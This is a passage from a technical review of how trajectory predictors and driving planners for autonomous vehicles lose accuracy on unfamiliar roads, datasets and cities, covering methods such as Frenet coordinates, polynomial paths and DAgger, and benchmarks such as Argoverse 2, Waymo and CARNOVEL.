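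MTR's FDE was 1.59 metres on both familiar and held-out scenes, but its collision rate rose from 0.044 to 0.100. The recorded paths also had a higher collision rate in the held-out scenes, 0.017 compared with 0.005 in the familiar ones, an increase of 240%. The overlaps between recorded paths presumably reflect very close passes and measurement error more than real crashes. In tighter traffic, a forecast path with the same error in metres is more likely to collide with another road user. The higher collision rate is a real danger, but it would occur even if the model were equally familiar with both kinds of scene.

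Their remedy gave risky examples more weight, supplied the risk score as an input, and added a collision loss, which favours predicted paths that avoid other road users. It reduced MTR's collision rate on held-out scenes from 0.100 to 0.086, but increased its FDE from 1.59 to 1.91 metres. Without the collision loss, the rate was 0.103, so the weights and the score did not reduce collisions by themselves. This fits the earlier findings that reweighting often has little effect on large networks.

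*LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) comes closer to separating unfamiliarity from difficulty. It describes each road user's situation with two labels, each with 11 possible values. One summarises the road user's own motion and surroundings, such as speed, lane and nearby stop signs, and the other summarises the nearby people and vehicles. In the "closed-world" test, both values occur in training but never together. In the "open-world" test, at least one of the values never occurs in training.

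The researchers measured difficulty by the error of a Kalman filter, a classical method that extrapolates from current motion. By this measure, the held-out cases in both tests were about 20% more difficult than the validation cases. The researchers averaged the predictors' errors over classes of difficulty so that the many easy cases would not dominate. For a small version of MTR, the average increase over three error measures was 5.0% with new combinations and 14.7% with new labels. Since difficulty rose by a similar amount in both tests, most of the 9.7-point difference probably comes from unfamiliarity. However, a Kalman filter cannot measure every kind of difficulty, and the two test sets contain different scenes.

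The smaller gap for new combinations suggests that the model can partly reuse what it learned about each label separately. Stoler and colleagues tried to strengthen this reuse by adding a set of small networks and another network that combines their outputs to suit the situation. They also trained the model to predict how difficult each case would be. They report that the gaps fell to 2.8% and 11.5%.

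Those figures compare the improved model on unfamiliar cases with the original model on familiar ones. The gap between the improved model's own results on familiar and unfamiliar cases was about 7% for new combinations, larger than the original model's 5%, and about 13% for new labels. The remedy reduced the final error on unfamiliar cases by about 3% in both tests, partly by improving the model on all cases.

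### Road-aligned coordinates

If unfamiliar road shapes cause errors, one answer is to describe roads so that they all look alike. Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, first built a test called Argoverse-shift. They described 245,000 Argoverse scenes by 21 features, such as how sharply the lane bends, and grouped the scenes into ten clusters. They trained on seven clusters and tested on the other three.

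Their remedy replaces ordinary $x$ and $y$ coordinates with Frenet coordinates. The distance along the centre of the lane is $s$, and the sideways distance from it is $d$. Digital maps store the centreline as points $p^1, p^2,\dots$ joined by straight segments. If a car at position $\mathbf{x}$ is alongside the segment that begins at $p^J$, and $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ is the nearest point on that segment, then

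$$s=\sum_{j=2}^{J}\lVert p^{j}-p^{j-1}\rVert+\lVert\tilde{\mathbf{x}}-p^J\rVert,\qquad d=\pm\lVert\mathbf{x}-\tilde{\mathbf{x}}\rVert,$$

with the sign showing the side of the lane. The program finally subtracts the value of $s$ at the first observed position.

Suppose a car enters a left-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres and follows the centreline at 10 metres per second. After three seconds it has travelled 30 metres along the arc, and its position is

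$$x=50\sin 0.6=28.2,\qquad y=50(1-\cos 0.6)=8.7.$$

After 30 metres on a straight road, the car would be at (30, 0). A model that had seen only straight roads might predict that point on the bend too and be wrong by 8.9 metres. In Frenet coordinates, the car is at $s=30$ and $d=0$ on both roads, so the same forecast is correct on both. The program then converts the forecast back to the real bend, so the network doesn't have to learn how to follow a curve.

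The table gives minFDE$_6$ in metres.

| Predictor | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Familiar, Frenet | Unfamiliar, Frenet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1.39 | 3.75 | 1.72 | 2.02 |
| WIMP | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| LaneGCN | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| HiVT | 1.21 | 1.38 | 1.24 | 1.26 |

The nearest-neighbour method forecasts from similar stored examples, so it fails badly when no stored road resembles the new one. LaneGCN's average error rose by only 5% on new real roads, but adversarial bends could put its forecasts off the road in two-thirds of scenes. The tests use different measures, but the contrast shows that worst-case results can differ greatly from an average over real roads.

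Frenet coordinates reduced the gap for the three stronger models from 5–15% to less than 2%, with a small loss of accuracy on familiar roads. This suggests that the main problem for these models was unfamiliar road geometry. The test scenes stayed the same, so if they had been inherently much harder, changing coordinates would probably not have closed most of the gap.

The method chooses the centreline that best matches the car's past path in distance and shape, which may be the wrong one if the car is about to turn off. Drivers also slow down for bends, so if the conversion hides the curvature and the network does not receive it in some other form, the same input corresponds to different speeds on different roads. The covariate shift then becomes partly a conditional shift.

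Stoler and colleagues also found almost no benefit in the later *SafeShift* experiments. When they gave MTR both ordinary and Frenet coordinates, its collision rate on the safety-relevant scenes went from 0.100 to 0.099. This may be because their data included pedestrians and cyclists, who often do not follow lanes, and because staying in lane does not prevent a collision at a junction. They also applied the clustering method of Ye and colleagues to the Waymo data, and MTR's FDE rose by only about 3% on the held-out clusters, from 1.50 to 1.55 metres. Road geometry may be a smaller problem for MTR trained on Waymo's more varied scenes than it was for the earlier Argoverse models.

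### Separating causes from coincidences

Frenet coordinates rely on a known fact, that cars tend to follow lanes. CaDeT, the method of Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, tries to learn from the data which parts of a scene matter. It calculates a relevance score for each neighbour and lane, and turns the scores into two sets of weights:

$$\alpha_C=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \alpha_S=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(-\frac{qk^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

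Here $q$ represents the road user whose path the model forecasts, $k$ represents the neighbours and lanes, and $d$ is the length of these vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If two neighbours score 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12 in the "causal" summary, and the "spurious" summary reverses these weights.

The random values that replace the spurious features during training come from a range that the program estimates from the other scenes in the batch. The program then penalises the variance of the loss across these replacements:

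$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}=\mathcal L+\lambda\,\operatorname{Var}_{i}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{all}}\mid \text{spurious summary}=i\big].$$

The main loss $\mathcal L$ uses only the causal summary, while $\mathcal L_{\text{all}}$ also uses the spurious one. After training, the model forecasts from the causal summary alone. The main loss combines negative log-likelihood for the predicted paths with a classification loss for choosing among them, so CaDeT keeps maximum likelihood and adds an invariance penalty.

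This procedure cannot guarantee that its "causal" and "spurious" summaries separate real causes from spurious correlations. A neighbour enters the spurious summary because its relevance score is low, and the main loss raises the score of any neighbour that helps predict the recorded futures. A misleading neighbour that predicts the training data well can therefore end up in the causal summary, where the penalty does not apply. The method is better suited to making the forecast insensitive to neighbours that already have low relevance scores.

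That is close to what the deletion test measures, and CaDeT does well on it. Removing the irrelevant road users changed CaDeT's error by 0.026 metres per scene, or about 8%, compared with about 20% for MTR. When CaDeT was trained on half the data, the change was only about 11%.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues also trained on three of the six Argoverse 2 cities and tested on the other three. Forecast-MAE's minFDE$_6$ was 1.61 metres in the unfamiliar cities, 8% higher than the 1.49 metres it achieved when training and test scenes both came from all six. CaDeT's minFDE$_6$ was about 1.18 metres in both tests, but its minADE$_6$ was lower in the unfamiliar cities, at 0.638 metres compared with 0.713. Training on fewer cities should not make a model more accurate in unfamiliar ones, so the two sets of test scenes may differ in difficulty. CaDeT's advantage over Forecast-MAE on the same unfamiliar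 scenes is better evidence, although the two models differ in much more than the penalty. All six cities also share Argoverse's sensors and map format, which would differ in another dataset.

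## Tests that train on one dataset and predict on another

Testing a predictor on another dataset changes the streets, and usually also the tracking software, the map format and the rule for choosing whose path to forecast. A company that brings its cars to a new country may change several of these at once, so cross-dataset tests resemble deployment more closely than tests that re-split one dataset. But cross-dataset tests also make it harder to tell which change caused an error.

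The measured drop in accuracy also depends on what is compared. Most researchers compare one model's errors on two datasets, so the difference again reflects both how unfamiliar the new dataset is to the model and how hard its scenes are to predict. The published tables often also allow a more direct test, which compares a model trained on the same dataset as the test scenes with a model trained on another dataset. The two comparisons can give opposite results.

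### Argoverse 2 to Waymo and back

Yao and colleagues trained three predictors on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo, then did the reverse. QCNet, with 7.6 million parameters, and Forecast-MAE, with 1.9 million, process paths as sequences of points. The researchers' own model, EP ("everything polynomial"), has 0.3 million parameters and represents paths and lanes as smooth curves. Yao's doctoral thesis, *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026), gives fuller results for both directions.

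Waymo's standard task gives a predictor 1.1 seconds of history, compared with five in Argoverse 2. The researchers gave every model five seconds of history and scored its predictions for the next 4.1 seconds, the remainder of a Waymo recording. They removed lane boundaries and junction labels, which Waymo does not fully provide, and kept one fully observed road user per scene, other than the recording car. This left about 200,000 training scenes from Argoverse 2 and 472,000 from Waymo. Removing the map details hardly changed the accuracy of QCNet and Forecast-MAE on Argoverse 2.

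Some differences remained. The models trained on Argoverse 2 learned to forecast six seconds ahead, while those trained on Waymo learned to forecast only 4.1 seconds ahead. QCNet ran out of memory on Waymo's dense maps, so the researchers limited the number of road users and map elements in each scene.

The table gives the thesis's minFDE$_6$ results in metres. EP-Q was trained to forecast all road users equally, whereas EP-F was trained to prioritise the one selected for scoring.

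| Predictor | Argoverse 2 → Argoverse 2 | Waymo → Argoverse 2 | Waymo → Waymo | Argoverse 2 → Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.701 | 1.210 | 0.700 | 1.016 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.792 | 1.369 | 0.829 | 1.537 |
| EP-F | 0.865 | 1.329 | 0.821 | 1.379 |
| EP-Q | 0.922 | 1.196 | 0.802 | 1.150 |

By the usual comparison, training on Waymo and testing on Argoverse 2 raised QCNet's minFDE$_6$ by 74% in the original paper (73% in the thesis) and EP-Q's by 49%. EP-Q seemed much less affected in the other direction. Its minADE$_1$ fell slightly, from 1.161 metres on Argoverse 2 to 1.139 on Waymo, although its minFDE$_6$ rose by 25%. Yao and colleagues had expected the larger Waymo dataset to produce more robust models and called the result surprising.

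Much of the surprise disappears when models are compared on the same test scenes. On Waymo, EP-Q had a minADE$_1$ of 0.821 metres when trained on Waymo, and its error was 39% higher when trained on Argoverse 2. On Argoverse 2, training on Waymo instead of Argoverse 2 raised its error by only 26%. The increases in minFDE$_6$ were 43% on Waymo and 30% on Argoverse 2. EP-Q therefore did lose accuracy in the move to Waymo, but its errors are generally lower on Waymo, which hid the loss. EP-F and Forecast-MAE also lost less accuracy in the move from Waymo to Argoverse 2 than in the reverse. QCNet lost more, with errors 73% higher on Argoverse 2 and 45% higher on Waymo. The memory limit may have hurt its training on Waymo, but raising that limit from 80 map elements to 150 between the paper and the thesis made almost no difference.

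This comparison is also biased, because the model trained on Waymo always had more than twice as much training data, whether it was tested on Waymo or on the other dataset. The figures therefore reflect both the unfamiliarity of the test data and the size of the training set. Even so, they are little evidence that the larger dataset made most of these predictors less robust.

Accuracy on the training benchmark was a poor guide to accuracy on another dataset. Of the four models trained on Argoverse 2, EP-Q had the highest error (minFDE$_1$) on that dataset, 2.83 metres compared with 2.30 for QCNet. On Waymo, EP-Q had the lowest error, 2.94 metres compared with 3.37 for QCNet.

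### How polynomial paths constrain a predictor

EP describes each path by a few control points $w_0,\dots,w_N$, which pull a smooth curve towards them:

$$p(\tau)=\sum_{n=0}^{N}\binom{N}{n}\tau^n(1-\tau)^{N-n}\,w_n,\qquad 0\le\tau\le 1,$$

where $\tau$ is the fraction of the time that has passed. Five seconds of history normally consist of 50 positions, or 100 numbers. EP uses a polynomial of degree five, which has six control points, or 12 numbers. Twelve numbers cannot reproduce every small wobble in the track, so the network has less opportunity to learn the quirks of one dataset's tracker.

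The forecast is a polynomial of degree six. The network predicts the road user's position, velocity and acceleration three and six seconds ahead. These six values and the present position determine the polynomial's seven control points exactly. Every forecast therefore starts at the road user's present position and is smooth, whereas a network that outputs 60 separate positions has to learn both properties from data.

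Restricting paths to polynomials reduces accuracy only slightly. Yao found that degree-six polynomials fit eight-second vehicle paths in Waymo with an average error of 3.7 centimetres lengthways and 1.6 centimetres sideways, far below any predictor's error.

Polynomials also remove one difference between the maps. Argoverse 2 stores a straight lane as two end points, while Waymo stores many points along it, so a network that reads the raw points receives different inputs for identical roads. EP fits a cubic curve with four control points to each piece of lane, which makes a straight lane look much the same from either source. The maps still differ after this step, because Waymo divides its roads into longer and more strongly curved segments.

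It is unclear how much of EP's robustness comes from the polynomials. EP also differs from QCNet in design and has about one twenty-fifth as many parameters, and the researchers did not test a comparably small model that used point sequences. When QCNet was trained only on the road users selected for scoring, its minFDE$_1$ rose by 72% in the move to Waymo, compared with 46% when it was trained on all road users. Dataset organisers select road users for unusual behaviour, so training on all of them probably exposes a model to a more ordinary mix of motion. In the opposite direction, training on all road users helped EP-Q but not QCNet.

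### Task difficulty and sensor noise

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on Argoverse 2. The first is that their changes made the Waymo task too easy. Waymo's organisers favoured road users who leave a straight path or change speed. Starting the forecast 3.9 seconds later puts part of the manoeuvre in the observed past, so a model trained on these scenes has less turning and braking to predict.

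To check this, they divided the distance that each road user actually covered by the distance expected at constant velocity:

$$d=\frac{R\,(p_{\text{end}}-p_{\text{start}})}{4.1\,|v_{\text{start}}|},$$

where $R$ rotates the path so that the road user initially faces along the first axis. A car that continues straight ahead at 10 metres per second covers 41 metres and scores (1, 0). If it brakes and covers 20.5 metres, it scores (0.5, 0). With the later start, the scores lay closer to (1, 0), so Waymo had indeed become easier. But this compares Waymo with itself. The errors of models tested at home give some evidence that it was also easier than Argoverse 2, since EP-Q's minADE$_1$ was 29% lower on Waymo, although it had more training data there. QCNet's minFDE$_6$ was practically identical on both.

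Their other explanation is sensor noise. Waymo's tracks are cleaner, and a model trained on them may treat measurement errors in Argoverse 2 as real movements. In the thesis, the average lengthways gap between a five-second vehicle track and its fitted polynomial was 5.1 centimetres in Argoverse 2 and 2.2 in Waymo. Forecasting magnifies errors of this size. If a model estimated speed from two positions half a second apart, each with an independent error of 5 centimetres, its speed would typically be off by 0.14 metres per second, which adds up to 58 centimetres after 4.1 seconds. A predictor can reduce this error by averaging over a longer history, but averaging helps less on clean tracks, so a model trained on them may not learn to do it.

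Yao adds that all the models used settings tuned for Argoverse 2, and does not attribute the result to any single cause. Adding known amounts of noise to Waymo tracks would test the noise explanation, but neither study included that experiment. If noise is responsible, the failure is partly a conditional shift, as with any change of tracker.

### New cities with the same sensors

Training on one city and testing on another within the same dataset avoids most of these complications. In *Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction*, Schlauch, Wirth and Klein (2024) trained CoverNet on either the Boston or the Singapore part of nuScenes. CoverNet takes a top-down image of the scene and assigns probabilities to 415 candidate paths. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the candidate closest to the recorded path, so it is trained by maximum likelihood in the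 strict sense.

In Boston, the model trained there had a minFDE$_1$ of 11.18 metres, while the model trained in Singapore had 12.76 metres, which is 14% higher. In Singapore, the Boston model's error was 11% higher than the local model's, at 12.77 metres compared with 11.54. The Boston training set was 56% larger than the Singapore one, so a shortage of data cannot explain the Boston model's higher error in Singapore. It may explain part of the Singapore model's higher error in Boston, since halving the complete nuScenes training set raised the error by 5%.

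Schlauch and colleagues also tested an alternative to plain maximum likelihood. They first taught the network which candidate paths stay on the drivable area, which requires only a map. They then trained it on recorded futures with a penalty for moving away from the parameters $\theta^*$ that it had learned in the first stage. For the last layer, the loss is

$$-\sum_i\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^{\mathsf T}P\,(\theta-\theta^*),$$

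where the matrix $P$ is large in the directions that the first stage determined precisely. In Bayesian terms, the knowledge about roads serves as a prior. The method also changes the network so that it keeps dissimilar inputs apart, and replaces its last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which becomes less certain far from the training data.

For the model trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, the new architecture lowered the error from 12.77 to 11.27 metres, and the prior lowered it further to 10.95. For the model trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, the architecture lowered the error from 12.76 to 12.20 metres, and the prior lowered it only to 12.18. Most of the improvement therefore came from the architecture. The complete method was also more accurate when trained and tested in the same city, so the loss of accuracy from changing cities stayed at 11% in Singapore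 and grew to 20% in Boston.

The researchers repeated the test in Argoverse 2. Plain CoverNet trained in Miami had an error of 10.28 metres there and 11.01 in the other five cities. The version trained in Palo Alto had an error of 12.13 metres there and 12.24 elsewhere. These figures come from different test scenes, so they do not isolate the effect of the city. Reducing the full Argoverse 2 training set to a tenth of its size raised the error by 28%, more than any change of city did for plain CoverNet.

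### Scooters, drones and new junctions

Accuracy can fall far more when the traffic itself is different. *HetroD* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 17.5 hours of traffic by drone at six places in Taiwan, where scooters outnumbered cars. Riders weave between lanes, jump queues and make hook turns, in which they cross a junction before turning. The paper tested MTR across this dataset, nuScenes, Waymo and SinD, a drone dataset from China. The table gives the Brier-FDE, which is the final error in metres plus a penalty of up to 1 for giving the best path a low probability.

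| Tested on | Trained on nuScenes | Trained on Waymo | Trained on SinD | Trained on HetroD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.95 | 4.01 | 16.07 | 21.39 |
| Waymo | 10.43 | 2.28 | 26.34 | 26.49 |
| SinD | 5.14 | 4.26 | 2.06 | 3.71 |
| HetroD | 6.76 | 6.71 | 3.30 | 0.44 |

Models trained on drone data did very badly on nuScenes and Waymo, with errors of 16 to 26. The model trained on Waymo had a lower error on HetroD, 6.71, but this was 15 times the error of a model trained on HetroD itself. On Waymo, the error of the drone-trained model was 12 times that of a model trained on Waymo.

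The local result on HetroD is unusually good because the training and test scenes came from the same junctions. When Chen and colleagues tested MTR at HetroD locations absent from its training data, its error rose 166%, from 0.44 to 1.17. Wayformer's error rose 104%. Testing at a different time of day changed the errors by 5% or less. The networks had apparently learned much about particular junctions, which would help a bus on a fixed route but not a car in a new city. The Waymo-trained model's error is about 15 times the local result, but about six times the 1.17 at new junctions in Taiwan.

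Chen and colleagues suspect that the camera's viewpoint causes much of the remaining gap. A drone records every road user continuously, while a car records only fragments of some tracks because other vehicles block its view. As evidence, they point out that MTR still performed poorly when given typical path endpoints from the test dataset. That rules out mismatched endpoints as the explanation, but the datasets also differ in country, speed and vehicle type. A model trained at crowded junctions may have had too few examples of fast cars. Recording the same traffic from a drone and a car at once would separate the effect of viewpoint from that of behaviour.

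### Predicting which datasets transfer

Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison, of 24 datasets, in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*. They trained a reduced version of QCNet on each dataset and tested it without adaptation on the other 23, for 552 train-test pairs. They then examined whether a measure of similarity between two datasets could predict the error.

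Their measure starts with a separate network that learns from all 24 datasets. It compresses each road user's past, together with any map, into 32 numbers, from which it must reconstruct the past and predict the future. The researchers average these numbers over each scene and then over each dataset. They also calculate a covariance matrix that combines the variation between scenes with the variation among road users within them. Each dataset becomes a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. For evaluation dataset $e$ and training dataset $t$, the KL divergence is

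$$D(e\,\|\,t)=\tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_t^{-1}\Sigma_e)+(\mu_t-\mu_e)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_t^{-1}(\mu_t-\mu_e)-32+\log\frac{\det\Sigma_t}{\det\Sigma_e}\Big].$$

The divergence is large when evaluation scenes lie where the training dataset has little variation, so it depends on the direction of transfer. In one dimension, suppose two datasets have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 10. Training on the broad one and testing on the narrow one gives a divergence of 1.8, while the reverse gives 47. Between the real datasets, the divergence was 358 when training on Waymo and testing on nuScenes, and 36,602 in the opposite direction. MTR's results in the HetroD experiment fit this pattern, with an error of 4.01 from Waymo to nuScenes and 10.43 the other way.

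Across the 552 pairs, the rank correlation between divergence and minADE$_6$ was 0.81, where 1 would mean that the divergence put all pairs in the correct order. The ratio of mean speeds in the two datasets alone had a correlation of 0.62, so much of the pattern can be found without a neural network. Three other distances between the same embeddings, all symmetric, had correlations of only 0.41 to 0.48, which suggests that much of the information is in the direction of transfer.

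An important limitation of the correlation is that Westny and colleagues predicted absolute error, which depends on how hard the test dataset is even for a model trained on it. Fast traffic, for instance, produces larger errors in metres than slow traffic. Dividing each error by that of a model trained on the test dataset would have isolated the accuracy lost in transfer. The 552 pairs also reuse the same 24 datasets, so they are not 552 independent observations.

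The 32 numbers depend only on the inputs, so two datasets with identical inputs but different futures would have a divergence of zero. The strong correlation therefore fits the view that covariate shift causes many of the failures. It does not rule out conditional shift, because places with unfamiliar roads and traffic often also have unfamiliar customs.

The embeddings also suggest that differences in the kind of road user are a bigger obstacle than differences in camera viewpoint. Several drone datasets, including SinD, had low divergence from datasets recorded by cars, while pedestrian datasets were far from nearly all the others.

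### Pedestrians in new places

Researchers who predict pedestrian motion have long used ETH-UCY to test models in unfamiliar places, training on four of its locations and testing on the fifth. In the version that Westny and colleagues used, each location supplies only about 4,000 examples, so a model learns from roughly 16,000. The protocol normally includes no model trained at the held-out location, so it measures the error in a new place but not how much of that error is due to the place being new.

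In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2020), Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues found that assuming constant velocity could give more accurate forecasts than the best neural networks of the time. They concluded that the networks had learned features of the training locations, such as the directions in which people usually turned, and that this made their predictions less accurate elsewhere. A constant-velocity model avoids this problem because it isn't fitted to any location. It is also a good approximation for most pedestrians over a few seconds, so it is hard to beat on average, even for a model that handles the rare difficult cases better.

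Published errors have fallen considerably since then. *Schrödinger's Cat* (Phan, Wiese and Ommer, 2026) lists results for several predictors alongside its own model, GARFIELD, which takes an image and, optionally, some known positions, and predicts how chosen points will move. GARFIELD learned from automatically tracked points in 20 million general videos. "Zero-shot" in the table means GARFIELD had no training on pedestrian benchmarks. The figures are ADE in metres.

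| Predictor | ETH | Hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | 1.09 | 0.79 |
| Social-GAN | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| IDM | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| GARFIELD, zero-shot | 1.09 | 0.41 |
| GARFIELD, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.29 |

Part of the progress from Social-LSTM to IDM comes from how the models are scored. Social-LSTM outputs one path, while later models are usually scored on the best of 20 paths. A constant-velocity model also outputs one path, so a fair comparison with newer models has to give it the same number of paths, for example by varying the direction at random. Phan and colleagues did not include such a baseline.

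Without fine-tuning, GARFIELD had 2.7 times IDM's error at both locations. Fine-tuning for fewer than 15,000 steps reduced this to about twice IDM's error. Twenty million videos were thus less useful than a much smaller amount of relevant pedestrian data. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since GARFIELD was trained to fill in motion between known positions, not to extrapolate from the past. When given no future positions, it tends to predict a nearly static scene.

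Larger general models may not predict motion better. In *Envisioning the Future, One Step at a Time*, Baumann, Wiese and colleagues (2026) compared video generators with a 665-million-parameter motion model on 95 varied clips. With five attempts each, the motion model had an error of 0.029 on their scale, compared with 0.039 for a 14-billion-parameter generator. A video generator also has to predict the appearance of every pixel, so much of its capacity goes to details that a trajectory forecast doesn't need. The clips were not a pedestrian benchmark, so they provide only indirect evidence about traffic.

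### More data and larger models

Training on several datasets at once is the most direct way to expose a predictor to more kinds of scenes. *UniTraj* (2024), a framework that converts several driving datasets to a common format, showed that predictors lost much of their accuracy when tested on a dataset they had not been trained on, but that larger and more diverse training data improved them substantially. A model trained on the combined data achieved a new best result on nuScenes. Because the combined data included nuScenes, that result measures the value of extra data on a dataset the model has already seen, which is an easier test than prediction on an entirely new one.

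Training on a larger foreign dataset sometimes gives a lower error than training on the local one. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, Wayformer had an error of 2.67 on nuScenes when trained on only 30% of Waymo's training data, and 2.99 when trained on nuScenes itself. MTR did worse with the foreign data, with an error of 4.01 when trained on Waymo and 2.95 when trained on nuScenes, so the benefit depends on the network.

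In *DeepUrban*, Selzer and Flohr (2026) trained the predictor ScePT on 500 scenes from nuScenes, then added 505 drone scenes from a busy junction in Munich. On nuScenes, the vehicle FDE after four seconds fell by 44%, from 3.00 to 1.67 metres. The pedestrian FDE fell by only 6%, even though pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users made up 97% of the Munich tracks.

The reason vehicles benefited so much is unclear. A model trained only on Munich had a vehicle FDE of 3.05 metres on nuScenes, almost the same as the model trained on nuScenes. Unfamiliarity with nuScenes was therefore not the main source of error, and the nuScenes model may have had too few examples. Adding 505 more nuScenes scenes instead would have shown whether the Munich data helped for any reason other than its size, but the paper does not report that comparison.

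Other results from the same work show that extra data can also make predictions worse. For vehicles in San Francisco, training on the Munich junction gave an FDE of 0.80 metres. Adding two more German locations raised it to 0.98 metres, while adding recordings from San Francisco as well lowered it to 0.60 metres. One of the German locations was a car park, and the model may have learned little about a four-way junction from the irregular driving there. In the theory's terms, more examples help only if they provide information about the parameters that matter in the new place.

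The best evidence for larger models comes from Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), which used 500,000 hours of driving. The paper reports that performance improved as a power law of training compute, much as it does for language models, and that the ideal number of parameters grows 1.5 times as fast as the ideal amount of data. But a power law for average performance on one company's driving does not show how quickly errors fall in places its cars have never visited. Testing that would require training models of several sizes on the same cities and measuring each one's loss in a city excluded from training.

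## Simulated driving on unfamiliar roads

In every test so far, the inputs came from a recording, so a predictor that placed a car two metres too far to the left still received the car's true position at the next step. When a model's output steers a car, an error changes where the car goes and therefore what its sensors record next.

This happens most directly with planners, models that output the path their own car should follow. Many planners learn by imitation, with the same kinds of loss as trajectory predictors. For a planner, $x$ is the scene and $y$ is the path an expert driver took. Forecasts of other people's movements have a less direct effect, for example by making the car brake when it should not.

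### How one error leads to the next

Suppose a planner lets the car drift 20 centimetres towards the kerb. The expert rarely drove that close to the kerb, so the training data contain few examples of how to steer back, and the planner's next output is more likely to be wrong. The planner's own driving has caused covariate shift in the strict sense, even on the roads where the expert recorded the training data.

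Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a driving policy $\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert $\pi^*$ in situations from the expert's own drives. If a drive has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, the expected total cost $J$ satisfies

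$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

If errors did not affect later inputs, the extra cost would be at most $T\varepsilon$. A policy that makes five decisions a second for 20 seconds has $T=100$. With an error rate of one in 1,000 decisions, it makes 0.1 wrong decisions per drive on average if it recovers immediately after each error. If its first error puts it off course for the rest of the drive, the average is 4.9, and the bound is 10. Doubling the length of the drive raises the first average to 0.2 and the second to 18.8.

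Growth becomes linear again if the policy is accurate in the situations its own actions lead to. Let $\varepsilon$ now be its error rate there, and let $u$ be the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Then $J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$. On a wide, empty road $u$ is small because the expert can steer back within a second or two, but next to a steep drop it may be as large as $T$.

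### Collecting expert corrections

Nobody knows which situations a policy will reach until it has driven. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which alternates between driving and training:

1. Train a policy on the expert's drives.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add these examples to the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

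The procedure keeps whichever policy does best in validation. If the loss is strongly convex and the number of rounds is roughly proportional to $T$, at least one policy's error in the situations it encounters is close to $\varepsilon_N$, the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected. But $\varepsilon_N$ can be large if the model family is too simple.

In one test, a linear model fitted by least squares with a small penalty steered a go-kart in a racing game using a 25-by-19-pixel image. Training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never after 15.

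Maximum likelihood can avoid quadratic growth, however. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) study imitation with the log loss, which is the NLL. They assume a deterministic expert, a model family that contains the expert's policy, and a policy that uses the same parameters at every step. For a given number of recorded drives, their bound on the extra cost then grows only linearly with the length of the drive. The proof compares the probabilities of whole drives instead of adding up errors step by step. They also show that expert corrections cannot improve on this bound in general without further assumptions. As in the theorem of Ge and colleagues, maximum likelihood performs well when the model is well specified.

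This analysis does not fit steering well. As Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, it requires the policy to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. A policy can do that with a chess move, but its steering angle will always be slightly off. They construct systems in which disturbances die away by themselves, yet the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator, relative to its error on the expert's data, grows exponentially with the number of steps. Each system has two possible versions that look almost the same in the recordings, and actions that imitate the expert in one version can destabilise the other. In their simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than any learned policy.

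These are worst cases, and nothing shows that ordinary cars behave like them. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that simple imitation avoids the problem if the expert's data are varied enough, so a driver who stays exactly in the middle of the lane may provide poor training data.

### Roundabouts after training in a simple town

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when the roads change as well. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with several artificial towns. Planners trained in Town01 had achieved nearly 100% success in Town02, which suggested that they generalised well. The paper's CARNOVEL benchmark tests planners on features that Town01 lacks, such as roundabouts, hills and turns that are not right-angled.

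All the planners learned from CARLA's rule-based autopilot in Town01. A run counted as successful if the car reached its destination without an infraction. The table shows success rates as percentages, with the published margins.

| Planner | Abnormal turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 65.7 ± 7.4 | 60.0 ± 29.3 | 20.0 ± 0.0 |
| Learning by cheating | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 8.0 ± 11.0 |
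| The same, with exact positions | 2.9 ± 6.4 | 5.0 ± 11.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Deep imitative model | 74.3 ± 11.3 | 70.0 ± 10.5 | 20.0 ± 9.4 |
| Ensemble, best score | 68.6 ± 9.0 | 75.0 ± 0.0 | 6.0 ± 9.7 |
| Ensemble, average score | 84.3 ± 14.2 | 97.5 ± 7.9 | 38.0 ± 6.3 |
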